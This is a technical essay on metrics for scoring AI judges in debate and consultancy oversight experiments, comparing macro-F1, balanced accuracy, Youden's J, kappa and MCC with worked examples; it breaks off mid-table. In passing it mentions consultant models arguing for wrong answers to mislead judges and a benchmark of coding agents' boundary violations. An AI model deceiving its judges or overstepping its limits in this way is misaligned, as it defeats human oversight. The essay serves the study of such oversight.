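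Forced advocacy increases the number of wrong answers in consultancy, but it can make each one easier for the judge to catch. GPT-4 was a poor liar in Michael and colleagues' experiments, and Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges were worse at catching wrong answers that the consultant had chosen itself. A model prompted to lie may therefore be a poor stand-in for one that has learned to mislead.

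Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest a measure that doesn't require any assumption about how often the consultant is right. It compares the probability the judge assigns to an agent's answer when the agent argues for the truth with the probability it assigns when the agent argues for a falsehood. The agent score difference is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second. If the judge assigns 0.8 to a truthful agent's answer and 0.6 to a lying agent's, the score is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the judge believes both completely, so the score is zero.

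### Choosing between two answers

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by having the judge choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. As Collot and colleagues note, such pairs are balanced by construction, which makes accuracy a suitable metric. The judge's leniency also stops mattering, because it must accept exactly one answer in each pair and can't raise its score by agreeing more often. Each choice either classifies both answers correctly or makes both kinds of error, so TPR, TNR and accuracy are equal.

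An AI judge can favor whichever answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that position-flip rates, which measure how much a judge's choice depends on the order of the answers, ranged from 12–15% for MiniMax models to 32% for a small Qwen model. If the correct answer always came first, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues used that fixed order in runs where the judge read each debate only once. Reading each debate in both orders would lower such a judge's accuracy to 50%. Kenton and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order gave about the same average accuracy as using both orders, with half as many readings.

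A pair is balanced only if exactly one of its answers is correct. An experimenter with an answer key can arrange this, but two solutions written independently by models may both be right or both be wrong. A judge that must choose between two wrong solutions will endorse a wrong one, however skilled it is. Letting it reject both solves this but makes its leniency matter again. Elasky and Nakasako found that when both participants were wrong, judges still tended to endorse plausible-sounding arguments.

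## Does macro-F1 remove the problem?

Researchers who distrust accuracy when one kind of answer is much more common than the other often report macro-F1 instead. It averages the judge's separate scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by doing well on only the more common kind.

The F1 score for the "correct" class is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two numbers, so both have to be high for a good score. The F1 score for the "incorrect" class is the same calculation for rejections. It combines the TNR with the share of rejected answers that really are incorrect. In terms of the four counts:

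F1 for "correct" = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2 × true negatives / (2 × true negatives + false positives + false negatives)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "correct" + F1 for "incorrect") / 2

The hypothetical judge that endorses 72 of 80 correct answers and 10 of 20 incorrect ones makes 18 errors. Its F1 score is 0.889 (144/162) for correct answers and 0.526 (20/38) for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.708.

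Both formulas contain the same 18 errors, but these lower the score more when combined with 10 true negatives than with 72 true positives. If all 18 errors had been endorsements of incorrect answers, macro-F1 would have been 0.54. If all had been rejections of correct answers, it would have been 0.78. Accuracy would be 82% in every case.

### The case for macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 for their debate experiments because the share of correct answers varied between settings, and because consultancy made some judges more inclined to agree, which accuracy can reward.

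Elasky and colleagues give the example of a judge that always agrees with the consultant when 60.8% of the answers are correct. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but because it never rejects an answer, its F1 for "incorrect" is zero and its macro-F1 is only 0.378. The arithmetic is right, but they wrongly present the example as Opus 4.5's actual record in consultancy. According to the error rates in their paper, Opus 4.5 rejected 17 of 119 answers, and its macro-F1 was 0.615.

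A better example comes from the same pairing, where the proposer's defense changed Opus 4.5's judgments almost entirely by making it more lenient. Its accuracy rose by almost seven points, but its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.621 to 0.615.

### Debate's gains in macro-F1

Debate beat consultancy clearly in three of the five original pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
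|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) |

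Elasky and colleagues computed the intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples of the tasks, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the two protocols each time. For the last two pairings, they estimate that the test could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points, so a small benefit remains possible. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also depends on the judge's prompt, and was only 7.3 points with a simpler one.

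In the three pairings where debate helped, F1 for "incorrect" rose by 21 to 25 points and F1 for "correct" by only 4 to 7. Most of the gain in macro-F1 therefore came from "incorrect", the class with fewer answers, which macro-F1 weights the same as the larger class.

### The objection

In the comments on the post that announced these results, a researcher addressed as Julian, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, argued that F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Judges tend to agree with consultants, so consultancy could score lower than debate even if neither protocol helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

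Julian described a judge that guesses at random, endorsing half the answers in debate and 90% in consultancy. Julian put its score at 0.5 in debate and 0.18 in consultancy, and concluded that debate "looks way better but actually both are random."

The formula for macro-F1 makes it possible to check this. Let *p* be the prevalence and *q* the endorsement rate. A random judge endorses the same share of correct and incorrect answers, so its true positives are *p* × *q* of the batch. The denominator of F1 for "correct" is the number of endorsed answers plus the number of correct ones, or *p* + *q* as a share of the batch. The same reasoning applies to the "incorrect" class, with 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* in place of *p* and *q*. Averaging the two F1 scores gives:

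macro-F1 of a random judge = *pq* / (*p* + *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (2 − *p* − *q*)

When half the answers are correct, a random judge that endorses half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that endorses 90% has a macro-F1 of about 0.405. Julian was right about the direction of the bias, but in this example the bias is about 10 points, not 32.

The figure of 0.18 matches a different score, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which are 0.9 and 0.1 for the more lenient guesser. Julian first asked what Elasky and colleagues meant by F1, and the answer matters a lot. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. The table applies four possible readings of "F1" to Julian's example.

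| Score | Random judge endorses 50% | Random judge endorses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "correct" only | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1: average of the two F1 scores | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1: harmonic mean of average precision and average recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean of TPR and TNR | 0.50 | 0.18 |

So guessing more leniently can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the formula. Elasky and colleagues define macro-F1 as the average of the two F1 scores, but many researchers don't say which formula they use. Opitz examined 42 papers on recent language-processing competitions, where macro-F1 was the most common metric, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric.

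### Matching the prevalence

Julian's description of the bias holds only when half the answers are correct. More generally, as Opitz shows, a random judge gets its best possible macro-F1, which is 0.5 with two classes, only when its endorsement rate equals the prevalence. Here are the scores of random judges in batches with different shares of correct answers:

| Endorsement rate | 50% correct | 75% correct | 90% correct |
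|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

If 90% of the answers are correct, the evenly split judge does worst. Macro-F1 could then favor the protocol that makes judges more lenient, the reverse of what Julian feared. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, 60% to 74% of the answers were correct, so a moderately lenient judge loses little.

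Macro-F1 rewards good performance on each class, but it also rewards giving each verdict about as often as its class occurs in the dataset. Opitz suggests that this mixture may explain the metric's popularity. Rewarding matching frequencies makes macro-F1 a poor choice for anyone who wants a score that doesn't depend on the base rate.

### The reply

Elasky and colleagues accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge endorses answers and called this a problem with their paper. They then checked whether it could explain their results. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, where 73.7% of the answers were correct, they calculated the scores of random judges that endorsed as many answers as the real ones:

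| Protocol | Endorsement rate | Random judge | Real judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 79.0% | 0.498 | 0.833 |
| Consultancy | 86.4% | 0.487 | 0.692 |

Guessing accounts for a difference of about one point, while the observed gap was 14. (The reply describes the random judges as having the same precision and recall as the real ones, but the calculation matches only their endorsement rates.) The same formula gives a difference of no more than about two points for each of the other two pairings where debate helped. Julian's example describes a real flaw in the metric, but the flaw is far too small here to produce the reported gains.

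This check can mislead because a judge with some skill can gain much more macro-F1 from a change in leniency than a random judge can. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge endorses 60 of those and 4 of the 20 incorrect ones. A new protocol then raises the judge's TPR and FPR by 20 points each, so it endorses 76 correct answers and 8 incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%, but its macro-F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The macro-F1 of a random judge with the same endorsement rates rises only from 0.48 to 0.50, so the check would wrongly suggest that most of the real judge's gain came from better discrimination.

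The second part of the reply is stronger. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the comparison with Youden's J, which is zero for any random judge and ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. They also provided the accuracies Julian had requested. By then they had added three pairings on olympiad-level mathematics problems, making eight in all. The table gives debate's advantage over consultancy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

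| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
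| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |

These figures resolve Julian's objection. A random judge has a balanced accuracy of 50% no matter how many answers it endorses, so a change in the rate of guessing can't explain the gains. Debate has a clear advantage in the same five pairings on both metrics, so someone who rejected macro-F1 and used only accuracy would still conclude that debate helped in those five.

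The choice of metric matters more for the size of the gain. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code, the gain in balanced accuracy was almost twice the gain in accuracy. Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting more incorrect answers. These were about a quarter of the batch, so they have about a quarter of the weight in accuracy but half the weight in balanced accuracy. The macro-F1 gain of 14.0 points is close to the gain in balanced accuracy, but the two metrics agree less well in the example with 80 correct answers.

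The mathematics row for the Qwen3.5-35B judge remains puzzling. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.535 in consultancy to 0.690 in debate, a gain of 15.5 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 points and balanced accuracy by 6.3. According to the reply, between 55% and 78% of the stronger proposers' answers were correct, and at that prevalence no single set of verdicts would produce all three gains. The researchers may have pooled the three mathematics datasets differently for the two calculations. Until they explain the discrepancy, the smaller gains are safer to cite.

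Elasky and colleagues also use macro-F1 to explain why debate helped only some of the original pairings. They treat the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict and compare its macro-F1 with that of a judge who sees only the answer. Debate helped where the critic was clearly better. This explanation also holds with balanced accuracy, calculated from the error rates in their paper. By that measure, the critic led the judge by about 20 points in the larger Qwen pairing, 15 in the Gemini pairing and 11 in the Opus pairing. It was level with the judge in the smaller Qwen pairing and 6 points behind in the gpt-oss pairing. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

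### When the answers change too

Elasky and colleagues compared protocols on the same answers, so prevalence could not affect their comparison, but it can when each protocol produces its own answers. The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical judge whose endorsements rose from 82 to 86 in 100, either because the answers improved or because the judge became more lenient.

| | Correct answers | Correct ones endorsed | Incorrect ones endorsed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
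|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 80 | 72 | 10 | 82% | 0.708 |
| Better answers, same judge | 90 | 81 | 5 | 86% | 0.669 |
| Same answers, more lenient judge | 80 | 74 | 12 | 82% | 0.681 |

Macro-F1 falls in both cases, and it falls further when the answers improve, even though the judge's TPR and FPR haven't changed. When there are fewer incorrect answers, the judge's wrong rejections make up a larger share of all its rejections, so its F1 for "incorrect" drops from 0.53 to 0.42. A team that used macro-F1 to choose between these protocols could reject the one that produced better answers.

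The same effect makes it risky to compare macro-F1 scores across datasets. A judge that scores 0.67 on easy problems and 0.71 on harder ones may have the same error rates on both. Opitz recommends reporting accuracy alongside the average recall over the classes, which for two classes is balanced accuracy. If there are only a few classes, he also suggests giving the recall for each one, which for an AI judge means the TPR and TNR.

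### An F1 gain that disappeared

Even when two protocols use the same answers, one may score higher only because it happens to leave the judge with a more suitable level of leniency. A study from outside the debate literature shows how misleading this can be. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) tested whether language models could improve simple statistical models by suggesting how strongly each measurement should count. In one experiment, they trained models to predict diabetes in patients aged 29 or under and tested them on older patients. Diabetes affected 21.2% of patients in the training data and 49.5% in the test data.

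Each model produced a probability, and the researchers first counted anything above 0.5 as a prediction of diabetes. With this cutoff, the model informed by a language model scored 0.089 higher than the baseline (95% interval 0.039 to 0.143) on ordinary F1 for the diabetes class, not macro-F1. The researchers then set a separate cutoff for each model, including the baseline, using only the training data. The cutoff came out at 0.25 for every model, and the advantage disappeared.

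With its new cutoff, the baseline scored 0.724, well above the 0.647 that the informed model had scored with a cutoff of 0.5. The informed model had seemed better because it tended to give higher probabilities, which put more sick patients above the old cutoff. This raised its score in a population where the disease was more common, but the model was no better at separating sick patients from healthy ones. Langseth and colleagues found eight significant F1 gains across diabetes and heart disease with the fixed cutoff, and none remained significant after the cutoff changed.

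A consultancy judge may be in the same position as that baseline. The Qwen3.5-35B judge endorsed 86% of programs when 74% were correct, so it might have scored higher if it had been stricter. Neither the random-judge calculation nor the table of differences tests this, because both take the consultancy judge's leniency as given. Langseth and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff separately for every model, including baselines, without using the test data. The equivalent for AI judges would be to adjust the judge's strictness under each protocol on a separate set of labelled problems before comparing consultancy with debate.

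## Is balanced accuracy independent of the base rate?

Balanced accuracy leaves out precision, the part of macro-F1 that changes with prevalence, and simply averages the judge's TPR and TNR:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Youden's J puts the same information on another scale:

J = TPR − FPR = TPR + TNR − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5 has a balanced accuracy of 70% and a J of 0.4. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of 0, and perfect judgment gives 100% and 1. A negative J means that the judge endorses a larger share of the incorrect answers than of the correct ones. J is a linear function of balanced accuracy, so a gain of ten percentage points in balanced accuracy is always a gain of 0.2 in J.

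Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, trace the index to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. They explain it with students who take a yes/no exam, copy some of the answers from the professor's key and guess the rest. A student who copies half the answers has an expected J of 0.5, regardless of how often the student guesses "yes" or how many of the correct answers are "yes".

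Opitz gives a betting interpretation. Someone stakes one coin on each verdict at fair odds, so a right verdict pays more on the rarer kind of answer. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a right endorsement returns 100/80 = 1.25 coins and a right rejection returns 100/20 = 5. The hypothetical judge's 72 right endorsements return 90 coins and its ten right rejections return 50. Subtracting the 100 coins staked leaves a profit of 40 coins, or 0.4 per answer, which equals the judge's J.

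Elasky and colleagues report that debate cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three pairings where it helped, with little change in false negatives. Those figures are shares of all answers, so they can't be put directly into the formula above. Doing so would suggest that balanced accuracy rose by at most about five points, when it actually rose by 13 to 14.

### Why J matters for comparing models

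In a position paper from December 2025, which appeared at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Collot and colleagues argue that developers should choose their judges by balanced accuracy. They set three criteria for a judge metric:

- It should not change when the mix of classes in the labelled test set changes.
- It should not depend on which class the researchers call "positive".
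- It should reflect how well the judge recognises both classes.

Accuracy and macro-F1 fail the first criterion, and F1 for a single class fails all three. Reporting TPR and TNR separately would meet every criterion, but Collot and colleagues want a single number because one judge may have the higher TPR and another the higher TNR. Balanced accuracy ranks such judges by giving TPR and TNR equal weight, which implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

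Their main argument starts from what developers do with a judge, which is to compare models. Let *x* be the share of a model's answers that are correct and *y* the share that the judge endorses. The identity for the endorsement rate gives:

*y* = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *x*

If two models differ by Δ*x* in the share of correct answers, and the judge has the same error rates on both, the FPR cancels when one endorsement rate is subtracted from the other:

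Δ*y* = (TPR − FPR) × Δ*x* = J × Δ*x*

The gap between two models' endorsement rates is therefore the true gap in their accuracy multiplied by J. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 70%. The hypothetical judge endorses 74% of the first model's answers and 78% of the second's, so a gap of ten points becomes a gap of four. If J is zero, the gap disappears, and if J is negative, the judge endorses the worse model more often.

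### Two judges and 83 violations

Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Here a positive verdict means that the judge flagged a violation, but J would be the same if the labels were swapped.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
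| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 for violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but wrongly flags 64 more acceptable responses. Accuracy counts every error equally, so B scores higher. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the percentage of violations and the percentage of acceptable responses that a judge classifies correctly. The 16 violations are 19% of all violations, while the 64 false alarms are 7% of the acceptable responses, so A scores higher. With the same error rates, A would also score higher on accuracy if violations made up more than about 27% of the responses.

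Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge and that the other three metrics would have picked the wrong one. But their example doesn't show that A is better for ranking models. A preserves more of the difference between two models, but in a limited sample its flagging rate also varies more by chance, because A flags 20% of responses and B only 12%, and chance variation is larger for rates closer to one half. Suppose two models have violation rates of 6% and 10%, and each judge evaluates 1,000 responses from each model. On average, A would flag 18.2% of the first model's responses and 20.6% of the second's, while B would flag 10.5% and 12.4%. Either judge would put the models in the right order about nine times in ten.

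The second example in Collot and colleagues' paper counts against balanced accuracy. In it, one response in five is a violation. Judge A finds 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the acceptable responses, while judge B finds 20% and makes no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is 61% for A and 60% for B, so they again prefer A. But if two models had violation rates of 15% and 25%, A would reverse their order in about 2% of experiments with 1,000 responses per model, and B in about 1%. A judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference between models, but it doesn't always rank them more reliably.

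### The simulation

Collot and colleagues also compared the metrics in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had five models, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges. Every judge scored a sample of responses from each model, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Separately, they tested the judges on a labelled set and used each metric to choose one.

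| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss is the share of model pairs that the best judge ranks correctly minus the share that the chosen judge ranks correctly. Choosing by accuracy gives twice the loss of choosing by balanced accuracy, and choosing by F1 gives almost three times the loss. In further runs, balanced accuracy still gave the smallest loss for labelled sets of every size from 25 to 51,000 examples, and the loss from using accuracy more than doubled when violations became very rare.

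The judges in this simulation were much worse than the ones developers normally consider. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently and uniformly between zero and one. Half the judges therefore had an FPR above their TPR and tended to rank models backwards, and in one scenario in eight all three judges did. Accuracy can easily favor such a judge. If 10% of responses are violations, a judge that flags 5% of the violations and 10% of the acceptable responses has an accuracy of 81.5%. A judge that flags 80% of the violations and 25% of the acceptable responses is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 75.5%. Balanced accuracy avoids this mistake, which probably accounts for part of its lead. The advantage could be much smaller among judges that all do better than chance.

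The paper is also inconsistent about how much data the judges had. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. This might affect the exact percentages but probably not the ranking of the metrics, since balanced accuracy also came first when the researchers varied the sample sizes.

### What independence covers

Opitz calls a metric prevalence invariant if multiplying all the counts for one class by the same number does not change the score. If the hypothetical judge reads 200 incorrect answers instead of 20 and endorses 100 of them instead of 10, its TNR is still 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is still 70%.

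Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied the same idea to a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9. As they lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.85, while F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016. They add that these results do not apply to a classifier whose behavior changes with the class mix.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on the endorsement rate. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows why by tracking how J changes with the cutoff for a positive verdict. J is zero when the judge endorses nothing or everything, and for a judge with some skill it peaks in between. A protocol that only makes the judge readier to endorse can therefore raise or lower balanced accuracy, depending on the judge's initial cutoff.

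Balanced accuracy is independent of the base rate only if the judge's error rates stay constant when the base rate changes. They may change if the remaining incorrect answers are harder to catch.

The base rate also affects how precisely an experiment can measure balanced accuracy. If only five of 100 answers are incorrect, each verdict on an incorrect answer moves the score by ten points, while each verdict on a correct answer moves it by about half a point. If every answer is correct, TNR is undefined, and so is balanced accuracy. Under an open protocol with a very capable proposer, nearly every answer can be correct.

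*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) used simulations to show that J varies with prevalence when some reference labels are wrong. Suppose a test suite misses bugs and labels 10% of the incorrect programs as correct, and the hypothetical judge is no more likely to endorse those programs than other incorrect ones. When 80% of the programs are really correct, the judge's measured J is 0.39, close to its true value of 0.40. When only 20% are correct, the mislabelled programs make up a much larger share of the "correct" class, and the measured J drops to 0.29. The judge would seem to do worse on hard problems even though its error rates hadn't changed.

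### Cohen's kappa and the Matthews coefficient

Two other popular metrics also give a guessing judge a score of zero. Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. With *p* for the prevalence and *q* for the endorsement rate:

chance agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. Chicco and colleagues show that it equals J multiplied by a factor that depends on both base rates:

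MCC = J × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

The table applies the three metrics to the earlier example in which the hypothetical judge's endorsements rose from 82 to 86 in 100.

| | Correct answers | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 80 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Better answers, same judge | 90 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Same answers, more lenient judge | 80 | 66% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

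Kappa and MCC have the same fault here as macro-F1, since both fall further when the answers improve than when the judge becomes more lenient. Over a wider range of base rates, in the calculation by Baygin and colleagues, kappa fell from 0.700 to 0.014 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074, although the classifier's error rates did not change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared 9,261 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity and also found that both metrics are lower when prevalence is very low or very high.

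Researchers nevertheless choose kappa because they believe it copes with unbalanced classes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested AI judges on chatbot responses to users with psychosis, preferred kappa to F1 because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses kappa as the main metric in a large evaluation of AI judges and interprets the gap between raw agreement and kappa as how much agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate. But for Baygin and colleagues' classifier, that gap grows from 0.15 to 0.89 as prevalence falls, even though the classifier's ability to discriminate stays the same.

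Prevalence can't explain every low kappa, however. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges looked for boundary violations by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that were very rare. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to that rarity. Rarity can push kappa towards zero, but kappa always has the same sign as J, so a change in prevalence alone can't make it negative. Suppose one case in 100 is a violation, and the judge misses it and flags one acceptable case instead. Agreement is 98%, but kappa and J are both about −0.01. Balanced accuracy would also be slightly below chance, and one violation is far too few to evaluate the judge.

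There is a stronger case for reporting MCC alongside balanced accuracy. Chicco and colleagues favor MCC because a high value guarantees that TPR, TNR and precision are all high and that most rejected answers are incorrect. Balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, a classifier endorses 90,000 of 100,000 positive cases and rejects nine of ten negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is only 0.027. Only nine of its 10,009 rejections are right, so an AI judge that filtered answers this way would discard 10,000 correct answers to remove nine incorrect ones.

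MCC also accounts for the noise that complicated the two examples from Collot and colleagues, because the term *q*(1 − *q*) in its formula measures how much individual verdicts vary by chance. When two judges rule on the same batch, the one with the higher MCC is therefore better at detecting small differences between models with similar prevalence. In the first example, the judges' MCCs are almost equal (0.427 for A and 0.423 for B). In the second, MCC is 0.35 for A and 0.41 for B, which matches B's lower rate of ranking errors. Collot and colleagues did not include MCC in their simulation.

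This advantage depends on the judges seeing the same mix of answers. Chicco and colleagues themselves recommend J for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets. In their example, one classifier has a TPR and TNR of 0.7 on a dataset where half the cases are positive, and another has a TPR and TNR of 0.8 on a dataset where only 5% are. The second is better on both classes but has a lower MCC, 0.3 against 0.4. An open protocol and an assigned one can also differ in prevalence, so MCC could favor the protocol under which the judge has higher error rates on both classes.

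## Has the judge become more discerning, or only more willing to agree?

Balanced accuracy also changes with a judge's readiness to endorse answers, so it can't show by itself whether the judge has become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study uncertain perceptual decisions, provides separate measures of ability and readiness.

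*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that need opposite corrections. The models had to decide whether a request needed a tool, and their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

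### Evidence and the criterion

The theory assumes that a judge reading an answer gathers some amount of evidence that the answer is correct. Correct answers usually produce more evidence than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look odd. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. The judge endorses every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

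Two numbers then describe the judge. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. A positive c means a strict judge and a negative c a lenient one. Both can be calculated from the judge's error rates:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

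The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge with a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16 has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A judge with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.50 tells answers apart about as well, since its d′ is also about 2, but it is much more willing to say yes, since its c is about −1.

The table follows one hypothetical judge with a d′ of 1.5 as its criterion changes. In every row, 80% of the answers are correct.

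| Criterion | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = +1 | 40.1% | 4.0% | 51.3% | 0.505 | 68.1% |
| c = 0 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 0.711 | 77.3% |
| c = −0.5 | 89.4% | 40.1% | 83.5% | 0.745 | 74.7% |
| c = −1 | 96.0% | 59.9% | 84.8% | 0.712 | 68.1% |

As the criterion drops from 0 to −1, accuracy rises by more than seven points and balanced accuracy falls by about nine. Macro-F1 rises, then falls back to almost exactly its starting value. If two protocols produced the second and fourth rows, a researcher could report an improvement, a decline or no effect, depending on the metric, even though the judge discriminates equally well under both.

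The metrics disagree because each one peaks at a different criterion. Balanced accuracy is highest at c = 0, whatever the prevalence. Accuracy is highest at c = ln[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / d′, which is −0.92 for this judge. Leniency isn't always a defect, because a lenient criterion maximizes accuracy when most answers are correct.

### The ROC curve

The rows of the table are four points on the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every possible criterion. A judge that guesses lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and Youden's J is the height of a point above that diagonal. Changing the criterion moves the judge to another point on the same curve, whereas better discrimination raises the curve.

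The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination without depending on any one criterion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer produces more evidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With two bell curves of equal spread, a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86.

A set of yes/no verdicts gives only one point on the curve. To draw the rest, researchers need a graded score for each answer, such as a confidence rating, to which they can apply every possible cutoff. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, did this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered factual questions in 168,000 trials. The score was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer.

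Graded scores also let us test whether the two bell curves have the same spread. If they do, a plot of z(TPR) against z(FPR) is a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, which means the evidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. The models in that study were rating their own answers, so the slopes may be different for judges. But if the spreads are unequal, d′ calculated from one TPR and one FPR changes even when only the criterion has moved.

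### The Opus verdicts

Opus 4.5's verdicts on 119 puzzle answers are a good test because the proposer's defense made this judge much more lenient. The counts below come from the error shares Elasky and colleagues published. All the scores, including d′ and c, are new calculations from those counts. The last column treats the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict.

| | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic alone |
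|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers endorsed (of 72) | 47 | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| Incorrect answers endorsed (of 47) | 19 | 33 | 22 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
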